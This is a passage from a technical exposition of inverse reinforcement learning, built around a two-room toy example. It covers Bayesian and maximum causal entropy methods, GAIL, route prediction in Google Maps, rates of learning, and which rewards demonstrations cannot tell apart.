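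The mean is also the right reward to act on. A fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its expected value under the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The best policy for the mean reward is therefore the best policy given everything the observer knows. After three presses, the mean difference is about 0.45 in favour of B, so a helper should take the person to B. The mean doesn't show the 13 per cent chance that the person prefers A, which would matter if the helper could ask first or was about to lock the door to A permanently.

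The analyst's preferences from the Ng–Russell programme reappear in the prior. When most states probably have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace prior, which concentrates on rewards near zero. They prove that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under this prior. For planning problems, they suggest a prior with peaks at high and low rewards, since usually only a few goal states matter.

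Tabulating the posterior is infeasible with more than a handful of states, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps from one reward function to a neighbouring one and accepts or rejects each step according to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. It also tracks the current optimal policy and recomputes it only when a step makes some other action better, which avoids most of the planning. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect demonstrators, PolicyWalk recovered both rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's method.

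Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, found that the method made only a small, though consistent, improvement on the reward function it started from. They called its likelihood an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. The original formula treats the denominator in the product above as a constant, although it changes with the reward. Adding 1 to the reward in both rooms doesn't affect any choice, but without the denominator it multiplies the weight of that reward function by about 7.4 for every press observed. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used the complete formula and also put a prior on the temperature, so that the observer learns both what the demonstrator wants and how reliable they are. The policies they derived scored higher on the demonstrator's reward function than the demonstrator's own policy did.

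Using the ordinary $Q^*$ causes a subtler problem. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the kitchen. The left door opens onto one of them, and the right door opens onto a landing where the other two split. The doors have equal $Q^*$, so the model gives the left-hand route a probability of one half and each of the others one quarter. Rawat and Rust use the term *label bias* for this tendency to give routes with fewer branches a higher probability even when the rewards are equal. The soft Bellman equation removes it. Without discounting, the landing's two exits add log 2 to its value, and each route gets a probability of one third. In the two-room world the ordinary and soft versions agree, because both rooms have the same exits.

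### Maximum causal entropy

The Boltzmann formula has so far been an assumption. Ziebart and colleagues derived it from Abbeel and Ng's condition that a policy match the demonstrator's feature expectations. Many policies meet this condition, and Abbeel and Ng had no principled way to choose among them. The *principle of maximum entropy*, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is to choose the least committed distribution that fits the known facts. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures this lack of commitment. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

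Applied to a policy, the principle gives the problem

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E.$$

The method maximises the policy's *causal entropy* while requiring its feature expectations to equal the demonstrator's. Causal entropy is the discounted total of the agent's uncertainty at each choice, given what it knows at the time.

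The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a multiplier to each feature and add the result to the objective:

$$L(\pi, w) = H(\pi) + w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy. For fixed $w$, the term $w \cdot \mu_E$ is a constant. What remains is the expected discounted total of $w \cdot \phi$, plus a bonus for randomness. The multipliers therefore act as reward weights, even though the problem began with no reward in it.

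The best policy for given weights follows one state at a time. The agent chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a Q_a - \sum_a q_a \log q_a$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

$$Q_a - \log q_a - 1 - \eta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_a = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b}}.$$

Substituting this back gives a value of $\log \sum_a e^{Q_a}$. These two results are the Boltzmann formula and the soft Bellman equation at temperature 1. Fixing the temperature does not restrict the model here, because increasing the weights has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

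It remains to find the weights. Let $\pi_w$ be the best policy for $w$. The right weights minimise $L(\pi_w, w)$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is simply $\mu(\pi_w) - \mu_E$, since at the maximum a small change in the policy has no first-order effect. A step downhill therefore moves the weights in the direction

$$\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w),$$

the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the demonstrator visits B more than the current reward predicts, B's weight goes up.

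The full algorithm is:

1. Average the discounted feature counts over the demonstrations to get $\mu_E$.
2. Start with any weights $w$.
3. In a backward pass, solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward $w \cdot \phi$ and read off the policy $\pi_w$.
4. In a forward pass, start from the initial states and follow $\pi_w$ through the dynamics to compute how often it visits each state and takes each action. This gives $\mu(\pi_w)$.
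5. Add a small multiple of $\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w)$ to the weights, and return to step 3 until the difference is negligible.

Someone who starts in A and presses "go to B" 62.2 per cent of the time has feature expectations of 1.378 for A and 0.622 for B. When both weights are zero, the model gives each button equal probability, so its feature expectations are 1.5 and 0.5. The first step lowers A's weight and raises B's by the same amount, and the weights eventually settle at −0.5 and 0.5. The difference of 1 between them is correct, but the individual weights depend on their starting values.

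A learner could match the pacing demonstrator's feature expectations of (4/3, 2/3) by picking a destination at random at the start and sticking to it. Maximum causal entropy instead selects a policy that presses "go to B" with probability two thirds at every step. This policy doesn't pace either. If a demonstrator never presses "go to A", no finite weights can reproduce the behaviour, so the weights grow without limit unless the analyst penalises large ones or allows a small mismatch.

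Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss when an adversary may choose any behaviour with the observed feature expectations. The loss is larger the lower the probability the predictor assigned to what happened. This result supports using the policy to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that people choose their actions this way.

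### Why the entropy has to be causal

An earlier version, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Ziebart and others published in 2008, maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. In a world where actions have certain outcomes, this comes to the same thing. In a random world it doesn't, because a trajectory includes the environment's dice rolls as well as the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the total into two parts:

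$$\text{trajectory entropy} = \text{entropy of the state transitions} + \text{causal entropy}.$$

Maximising the sum rewards an agent for taking actions with unpredictable results. Suppose one button always leads to a blue room, another leads to a red or a green room with equal probability, and all three rooms are equally good. The causal model assigns each button a probability of one half. The older model assigns the second button two thirds, because its random outcome adds log 2 to the trajectory entropy. If a person pressed each button half the time, an observer using the older model would wrongly infer that the person disliked the red and green rooms. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra term "bonus entropy".

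Ziebart and colleagues object that an agent deciding now doesn't know which states will come up later, so a model of the decision must not depend on them. Ordinary conditional entropy conditions each action on the entire state sequence, which treats people as if they knew in advance how chance events would turn out.

### Errors, hidden preferences or a taste for randomness

Economists had reached the same equations two decades earlier. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, such as Rust's model of Harold Zurcher, the person always takes the best action, but which action is best depends partly on things the observer can't see. At each step, every action $a$ has a private bonus or penalty $\varepsilon_a$, and the person picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a$. Economists usually assume that these *preference shocks* are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like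 curve with a longer tail on the right.

Kang proves that the resulting model is identical to the maximum entropy one. For shocks of unit scale, leaving aside a constant that centres them on zero, the probability that every action's total is below $x$ is

$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x - Q_a)}\big) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-x} \sum_a e^{Q_a}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is again the Gumbel distribution, centred on $\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$. The expected value of the best option is therefore the soft value, and the probability that a given action is best is its Boltzmann probability. The same reward produces the same $Q$ and policy in both models, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish between the two.

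The models differ in what the noise represents. Economists assume that Zurcher had a good reason for every decision, and that his choices look random only because the observer doesn't know all his reasons. In the maximum entropy model, the agent likes randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust don't see why anyone would, though they cite work by Matějka and McKay that derives the same formula for one-off choices from the cost of gathering information. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the noise represents the agent's mistakes.

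The disagreement matters for helping someone, even though it can be ignored when forecasting their behaviour. Suppose a robot offers to take the person in A to B and keep them there, which is worth 1. If pressing "go to A" is a mistake, the person left alone earns only about 0.62, so the robot helps. If they press it for private reasons, being left alone is worth about 1.95, because they can take each button when its shock is favourable, and the robot roughly halves their welfare. The person behaves the same way in both cases. None of these models covers mistakes that always go in the same direction, such as consistently underrating the future.

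The shock interpretation also shows an odd property of the Boltzmann formula. If someone installs a second "go to B" button in each room, the model gives it its own shock, and the probability of going to B rises from 62 to 77 per cent, even though nothing else about the person or the rooms has changed. Predictions therefore depend on how the analyst lists the actions.

### Sampling and adversarial methods

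The maximum causal entropy algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation again each time the weights change. This is feasible for a grid but not for a robot arm, whose joint angles vary continuously. Bayesian IRL is even harder to scale. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had applied it only to relatively simple environments.

*Guided cost learning*, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the expected feature counts from samples. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the method generates trajectories with a working policy. This policy isn't the soft-optimal one, so the method reweights its trajectories. For example, a trajectory that appears twice as often as it should under the current reward gets half the weight. The method also runs a few rounds of reinforcement learning to bring the working policy closer to the soft-optimal one for the current reward, without waiting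 for it to converge. A neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, so nobody has to design the features by hand.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon, also from 2016, goes further and matches the demonstrator's whole occupancy measure. It trains two programs against each other. A discriminator $D$ looks at a state-action pair and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrator. The learner's policy tries to produce pairs that the discriminator takes for the demonstrator's:

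$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The first expectation is over the demonstrator's pairs and the second is over the learner's. Both are discounted, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on causal entropy. The learner must be able to act and collect samples, but it doesn't need a model of the dynamics.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D = d_E/(d_E + d_\pi)$, where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the two occupancy measures. In the two rooms, if the demonstrator always presses "go to B" and the learner stays in A, $D$ is 1 for everything the demonstrator does and 0 for everything the learner does. Once the learner copies the demonstrator perfectly, $D$ is one half for every pair they visit, so it contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

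Even before then, $\log D$ is a poor reward to reuse in another environment, because occupancy measures depend on the dynamics as well as on preferences. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. After training with GAIL, the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Adversarial IRL, a variant designed to separate the reward from the dynamics, learned a reward from which the ant could develop a new gait. GAIL is a powerful way to copy behaviour, but for recovering a reward it lacks much of what distinguished IRL from cloning.

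### Predicting routes

Ziebart's group first applied the maximum entropy method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. A University of Toronto lecture reproduces the results. The predicted routes overlapped with the actual ones by 78.8 per cent on average, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model based on Bayesian IRL, 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for minimising travel time. About 53 per cent of the maximum entropy predictions matched at least nine tenths of the route. The gains over the other methods are modest, and travel time alone explains most of what the drivers did.

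In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) addressed the same problem worldwide with a 360-million-parameter reward function. Their MDP has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the actions are the turns between them. The demonstrations are trips that users made with navigation switched on, and the reward depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit.

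The application suits IRL because every destination creates a different planning problem. A learned policy would have to cover every combination of location and destination, while a reward only has to cover each road and turn. Google can therefore compute the reward once, store it, and use an ordinary route-finding program to plan each route.

To make training feasible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and compressed the road graph. They also noticed that several classic methods differ mainly in how long they treat the traveller as noisy. Their algorithm, *receding horizon inverse planning*, uses a computationally demanding probabilistic model for the first $H$ steps away from the demonstrated route and a faster best-path search from there to the destination. Setting $H$ to 0 gives a form of maximum margin planning, 1 gives Bayesian IRL,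 and infinity gives maximum entropy IRL.

They report that the share of trips where the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's rose by a relative 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers. For driving worldwide, the share rose from about 43 per cent with a hand-designed cost function to about 50 per cent. There were no comparable worldwide data for two-wheelers, but in the metropolitan areas tested the share rose from about 45 to 56 per cent.

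In those same areas, the choice of probabilistic method made little difference. With the richest reward function, Bayesian IRL, maximum entropy and the new algorithm each exactly predicted between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of drives. Replacing a simple linear reward with the richest one raised the new algorithm's accuracy from 45.5 to 50.3 per cent. On this evidence, how much the reward function can express matters more than the precise model of noise.

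### How fast the estimates improve

With a probabilistic model, we can also estimate how much data an observer needs. In the two-room world, the typical error in the estimated reward difference after $n$ independent presses is about $4.1/\sqrt{n}$. This error is about 0.4 after a hundred presses, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,700.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same rate holds far more generally, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features in problems of fixed length whose states and actions may be continuous. The squared error in the weights falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. So does the gap between the learned model and the best one available, as measured by how well each predicts whole trajectories. Earlier guarantees for the gap gave only $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving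 the bound took four times the data instead of twice. IRL therefore had a weaker guarantee than behavioural cloning, which already had a $1/n$ guarantee without using the dynamics. The new result holds even if no reward in the chosen family fits the demonstrator exactly. In the deterministic case where one does fit, they show that no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

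In the theorem, an error in the weights counts only to the extent that it changes the predicted behaviour. Adding the same amount to both rooms' rewards doesn't change what the person does, so an error of that kind counts as zero, however large it is.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also qualify a standard claim about maximum causal entropy, that matching feature counts is the same as maximising the likelihood of the observed actions. The two are equivalent with unlimited data, or when each action has only one possible outcome. When data is limited and outcomes are random, the feature counts also reflect the demonstrator's luck. If someone presses a risky button and happens to land in a good room, the counts make them look as if they cared about that room more than they did. Luck doesn't distort the likelihood of the actions given the states in which the person took them, but this likelihood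 can have several local peaks, which makes it hard to maximise. Feature matching is always a convex problem, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a false optimum.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a single long record of behaviour in which each observation depends on the one before. They estimate the policy, compute a reward from it, and bound the error in the reward by the error in the policy. If the agent is assumed to be noisy, each reward leads to exactly one policy, but several rewards can still lead to the same policy, so they must use a least-squares rule to choose which reward to estimate.

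## Which rewards complete demonstrations cannot tell apart

Suppose an observer could watch the person in the two-room house forever, knew how the buttons work and had the right model of how the person chooses. There would be no sampling error, but the observer still couldn't determine the reward completely.

Two reward functions are *equivalent* if the agent behaves identically under both, given the same dynamics, discount factor and model of choice. All the rewards equivalent to the true one form its *equivalence class*. As data accumulate, the feasible reward set shrinks to this class but no further.

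Complete demonstrations fit more rewards than the earlier calculations suggest. An observer can compute $R(B) - R(A)$ from the frequencies of the two buttons only by assuming that the reward depends on the state alone. If the person may also care about which button they press or which way they move, the same frequencies fit people who want quite different things.

### Constants and scale

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the person's behaviour unchanged only if the process never ends. Suppose the person can leave for good through a front door and receives a reward of 0 from then on. Adding 1 to the reward for each step indoors then makes leaving less attractive, so how often the person leaves is evidence about the constant.

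Whether an observer can recover the scale of the rewards depends on the model of the agent. A flawless agent behaves the same whether a step in B is worth 1 or 1,000, but a Boltzmann-rational agent makes fewer mistakes when rewards are larger. At temperature 1, doubling the reward for B raises the frequency of "go to B" from 62 to 73 per cent. The temperature is measured in units of reward, so an observer who knows it can work out the scale from how often the agent makes mistakes.

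If the temperature is unknown, behaviour determines only the ratio of the rewards to the temperature, so van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set the temperature to 1 and express all rewards in those units. This convention is harmless when studying one person but risky when comparing two. Someone who presses "go to B" 73 per cent of the time may care twice as much about B as someone who presses it 62 per cent of the time, or may care equally and have half the temperature.

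### Potential shaping

A much larger family of equivalent rewards comes from *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $h(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for each move to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Along any path, the additions nearly all cancel. The agent gains $\gamma h(s_1)$ on entering $s_1$ and loses $h(s_1)$, discounted by $\gamma$, on the next step. Only the starting state's potential is left over:

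$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] = -h(s_0).$$

Every plan that starts in $s_0$ loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. A lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that shaping lowers the action value $Q(s,a)$ by $h(s)$ for every action in $s$. The differences between actions therefore stay the same, and so do the choices of both flawless and Boltzmann-rational agents. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping. In the two rooms, a potential of −2 everywhere adds 1 to the reward for each step.

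Now let the potential be 0 in A and 2 in B, and start from the true reward of 1 for each step spent in B:

- staying in A earns 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0;
- moving from A to B earns 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1;
- staying in B earns 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0;
- moving from B to A earns 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −1.

This reward describes a person who enjoys going to B, dislikes leaving it and gets nothing from being there. The best plan is still to go to B and stay, which is worth 1 from A and 0 from B. In A, the action values are still 0.5 for "go to A" and 1 for "go to B". In B, they fall from 1.5 and 2 under the true reward to −0.5 and 0. "Go to B" is still better by 0.5 in either room, so a Boltzmann-rational person at temperature 1 still presses it 62 per cent of the time.

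If the potential is 1 in B, the reward describes a different person, who doesn't care about the rooms and only likes pressing the button marked "go to B".

| Room and button | Likes being in B ($h(B)=0$) | Likes the "go to B" button ($h(B)=1$) | Likes going to B, dislikes leaving ($h(B)=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, "go to A" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In A, "go to B" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| In B, "go to A" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
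| In B, "go to B" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A potential of 3 gives another reward function, in which the person gets −0.5 for each step spent staying in B, −2 for leaving it and 1.5 for arriving. This person finds B mildly unpleasant but presses the same buttons as someone who loves it.

### One free value for each state

Potential shaping might be only one of many ways to disguise a reward. For a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward depends on the state and action, Cao and colleagues prove that it is the only one. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Their Theorem 1 holds that exactly one reward makes $\pi$ the agent's policy and $v$ its soft value:

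$$R(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $v$, and may choose $v$ freely. Replacing one $v$ with another changes the reward by potential shaping, where the potential is the old $v$ minus the new one.

Half of the proof shows that every reward that produces the policy fits the formula. A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy satisfies $\tau \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If we write $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state and solve for the reward, we get the formula with $V$ in place of $v$.

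The other half shows that any $v$ will do. Put the formula's reward into the soft Bellman equation and try $v$ as the solution. The terms for the next state cancel, and the right-hand side becomes

$$\tau \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{\tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)}{\tau}\right) = v(s) + \tau \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Cao and colleagues rule out any other solution by looking at the gap between the agent's actual value and $v$. They show that the largest gap is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it can't be positive, and that the smallest is at least $\gamma$ times itself, so it can't be negative. The gap is therefore zero in every state.

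Counting the free values gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies $k-1$ independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $nk - n(k-1) = n$ free values, one per state. The two-room house has four rewards and two observed frequencies, so two values are free. One is the constant, and the other is the potential of B relative to A that generated the columns of the table.

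The simplest choice is to set $v$ to zero everywhere, which makes the reward equal to $\tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, since it can be written down without solving a planning problem and always fits the behaviour perfectly. In the house it gives "go to B" about −0.47 and "go to A" about −0.97 in either room, which is the button-lover's reward minus a constant. Under this reward the agent has no reason to think ahead, because every state has the same value. The basic difficulty, according to Cao and colleagues, is that an action's value combines immediate reward with expected later reward, and the policy doesn't show how much comes from each.

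Complete demonstrations can still leave the reward undetermined when the process has a fixed end. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can change over time, the observer can choose the values at every step before the last.

### Rewiring one room

Equivalent rewards give the same predictions only while the house stays as it is. Suppose an electrician swaps the two wires in room A but not in room B. In A, the button marked "go to B" now keeps the person in A, and the button marked "go to A" takes them to B.

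A person who likes being in B should start pressing "go to A" when in A. Pressing it is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, while pressing the other button is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Suppose an observer inferred the reward in the last column of the table and stored it as a list of rewards for pressing buttons. The list gives a reward of 1 for pressing "go to B" in A. After the rewiring, that button keeps the agent in A, so an agent with this reward can press it at every step and collect 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ⋯ = 2. Pressing "go to A" earns nothing and takes the agent to B, where it can do no better. So the agent stays in A, while a person with the true reward goes to B. After the rewiring, a Boltzmann-rational person at temperature 1 would press "go to B" in A 38 per cent of the time under the true reward and 84 per cent of the time under the shaped reward.

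The prediction failed because the observer attached the reward to the button. It would have been right if the observer had stored a reward of 1 for moving from A to B, whichever button caused the move. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping in terms of moves preserves optimal behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor. But in the original house, pressing "go to B" in A and moving from A to B were the same event, so the observer can't tell from the demonstrations which of the two earned the reward.

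Rawat and Rust state the general result for rewards that depend on the state and action. Rewards that fit complete demonstrations equally well all give the same policy under the transition probabilities in the demonstrations, but they can give different policies under others.

### Moving reward between outcomes

Storing rewards by move introduces another ambiguity. Suppose a button leads to a red room or a green room with equal probability, and the person gets a reward of 1 for arriving in either. A reward of 2 for red and 0 for green has the same average, and so does 100 for red and −98 for green. The person can choose to press the button but can't control which room it leads to, so only the average affects their decision. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves these averages *S′-redistribution*, after the usual symbol for the next state.

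Moves that never happen are an extreme case. They have probability zero, so their rewards don't enter any average and can be anything. In the original house, pressing "go to B" in A never leaves someone in A. After the rewiring it can, and the record contains no evidence about the reward for that move.

Even a small change in the odds can make rewards that fit the old data disagree. Suppose the button now leads to red 60 per cent of the time. Under the true reward, pressing it still earns 1 on average. A reward of −4 for red and 6 for green also averages 1 under the old odds, but it averages 0 under the new ones. With 496 for red and −494 for green, the new average is 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change at all, the new average can be given any value by some reward that fits the old data perfectly.

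Their theorem assumes that the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, and only the shaping ambiguity remains. An analyst may have good reasons to restrict the reward this way, but those reasons don't come from the demonstrations.

### Why a flawless agent reveals less

A flawless person in the two-room house always presses "go to B". This behavior is consistent with any values for the two rooms, say 1 for A and 2 for B. To produce these values, the rewards for "go to B" must be exactly 0 in A and 1 in B. The rewards for "go to A" only have to be low enough to make that button worse, which means below 0.5 in A and below 1.5 in B. The true rewards, 0 in A and 1 in B, meet this condition, and so does minus one million in both rooms.

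All four rewards can therefore vary, within limits, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour leaves only two values free, because how often the person slips shows how much worse "go to A" is. Skalse and colleagues describe the equivalence class for a flawless agent who uses every optimal action. A reward belongs to the class if each state can be given a value that the optimal actions achieve exactly and every other action falls below. An observer who can't be sure that the agent uses every optimal action must also allow for unused actions that are equally good. Cao and colleagues point out that constant rewards then fit the behaviour too. They add that even if the observer can rule out such ties, a reward for doing whatever the agent was going to do still fits.

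An optimal agent may also leave some states unvisited. If it starts in state B and stays there, its demonstrations don't show what it would do in state A. They show only that the rewards in A are too low to make going there worthwhile. A Boltzmann-rational agent eventually tries everything it can reach, so its demonstrations are uninformative only about the rewards of unreachable states.

This advantage of the noisy agent depends heavily on unlimited data. If a step in B were worth 1,000 at temperature 1, the two buttons would differ in value by 500, and the person would press the worse one about once in $10^{217}$ presses. In theory the observer could measure this frequency, but any real record would show no mistakes.

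### A catalogue of ambiguities

Skalse and colleagues work out the equivalence classes for many kinds of evidence, including some without demonstrations. In each row of the table, the observer has unlimited data and a correct model of how the data was produced. Rewards may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

| What the observer knows exactly | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
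|---|---|
| The value of every action in every state | S′-redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Demonstrations by such an agent | The same, and any change to moves that are out of reach |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by a flawless agent who uses all the optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited |
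| The total reward of every complete history | Potential shaping with zero potential in the starting states, and any change to moves that are out of reach |
| Noisy choices between complete histories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in the starting states, and any change to moves that are out of reach |
| Noisy choices between fragments of histories | Changes to impossible moves only |

The last two rows concern people who compare recorded behaviours and pick the better one, with Boltzmann noise. Comparing fragments is very informative because a fragment can be a single move, which isolates an immediate reward from whatever follows it. Noise helps here, as it does with demonstrations, because a person who never errs reveals only the order of the fragments. In some environments, the rewards can be stretched or squeezed almost arbitrarily without changing that order. Two rewards that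 produce the same order can then have different best policies, because when outcomes depend on chance, the best policy depends on how much better one result is than another.

If two rewards give the same data, anything computed from that data is also the same for both. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy is the same for all shaped versions of a reward, so any algorithm that takes only the policy and the dynamics as input gives the same output for all of them. A maximum-margin criterion, a prior or a least-squares rule can select one of these rewards, but it cannot show whether that reward is the true one.

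How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. By Skalse and colleagues' test, evidence is sufficient for a use if any two rewards that would have produced the same evidence also lead to the same result in that use. The evidence from the house is sufficient for computing an optimal policy for the same house, since going to B is optimal under every reward in the earlier table. In a fixed environment, nearly all the evidence in the catalogue is sufficient for this purpose. The evidence from the house is not sufficient for predicting behaviour after a rewiring, because the same rewards then lead to different predictions.

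### Whether behaviour is all one needs

One could argue that the remaining ambiguity isn't real. On this view, two rewards that produce identical behaviour are two descriptions of the same person, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature, so it makes no sense to ask which one is true.

The reply is right about constants added to the reward in a process that never ends. No rewiring of the house could separate a person with rewards of 0 and 1 from a person with rewards of 5 and 6. The reply is wrong about the rest of the class, because behaviour in one house is not behaviour in general. A person who likes being in B and a person who likes the "go to B" button press the same buttons today, but they would press different ones after the rewiring. The record does not contain this difference, but observing the same person in two suitably different environments can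 reveal it. Cao and colleagues note that this is the Lucas critique applied to rewards.

The reply is stronger in the case of someone who likes going to B and dislikes leaving it. If that person's rewards really belong to moves, no rewiring will distinguish them from a person who likes being in B, so long as both discount the future in the same way, but a change in the discount factor would. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the person who likes being in B would press "go to B" 71 per cent of the time, because more of the benefit of pressing it lies in the future. The person who likes going there would press it only 52 per cent of the time, because being in A has become more valuable as a chance to make the move later.

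Even if nothing about the house or the person ever changes, demonstrations may not show a carer how to help. Suppose the carer can choose which room the person wakes up in. For a flawless person who likes being in B, waking up there is worth 2 and waking up in A is worth 1. The button-lover gets 1 either way. The person who likes going to B gets 0 from waking up in B and 1 from waking up in A, because the move is still to come. Shaping cancels out of comparisons between plans that start in the same place, but the carer has to compare starting places, so no amount of watching the person press buttons in this house will show which room is better for them.

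### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer can answer some questions without choosing among the rewards in the class, because the answer is the same for all of them. Van der Laan and colleagues identify an important group of these questions, those about the difference in value between two policies under the same dynamics, discount factor and starting states. Replacing one reward in the class with another changes the value of both policies by the same amount, so the difference stays the same.

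In the house, a person in A who always presses "go to B" does better than one who always presses "go to A". Someone who likes being in B gets 1 from the first policy and 0 from the second, as do the button-lover and the person who likes going to B. Using the logarithm of the observed policy as the reward gives about −0.95 and −1.95. These values make no sense as measures of welfare, but they also differ by 1. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore use the log policy as a stand-in for the reward. This lets them estimate how much better one policy is than another, with a confidence interval, without having to claim they have found the reward.

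The stand-in also works for some changes to the agent's options. Suppose the "go to A" button in room A is removed, so that anyone in A has to go to B. All the rewards in the table imply that the person will then press "go to B" in room B 67 per cent of the time, up from 62, because returning to A is slightly less attractive now that A no longer offers a choice. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the stand-in works in general when the analyst removes options, even if the agent also becomes more or less noisy. Removing a button is safe because the remaining buttons still lead where they did before, whereas swapping the wires changes where they lead.

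Economists have studied this question in more detail, and their results apply here because their model of choice is the same as the maximum entropy model. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) note that some of a model's predictions can be determined even when the model itself is not identified. They provide a general framework for checking which predictions are determined when people's options or payoffs change. They apply it to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' land use, and find both determined and undetermined predictions in each case.

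Suppose the person in the two-room house gets a bonus worth 0.5 for each press of "go to A". Every reward in the table then implies that they will press the two buttons equally often, because adding the same known amount to equivalent rewards leaves them equivalent. But if something instead doubles whatever they gain or lose while in B, the effect depends on the original reward. If they like being in B, they will press "go to B" 73 per cent of the time in both rooms. If they like the button, they will press it 66 per cent of the time in A and 76 per cent in B.

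*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a later paper by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, describes the set of fully determined predictions as narrow and looks instead at how much one can learn about the others. In the rewired house, for example, the original record alone is compatible with any frequency of "go to B" in room A after the rewiring, from almost never to almost always. If the observer also assumes that neither staying in B nor pressing "go to B" in A is less pleasant at the time than staying in A, then the potential of B must lie between 0 and 2, and the predicted frequency between 38 and 84 per cent.

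## Evidence and assumptions that narrow the set of possible rewards

Apart from the constant, unlimited watching leaves one number open in the two-room house. The person presses "go to B" 62 per cent of the time in either room, and every reward that fits has the same form: a bonus $D$ for each step spent in B, and a bonus $b$ for each press of "go to B". Both rooms have the same exits, so being in B is worth exactly $D$ more than being in A. Pressing "go to B" therefore gains $b$ now and $D$ one step later, and at temperature 1

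$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{go to B})}{\pi(\text{go to A})} = b + \gamma D.$$

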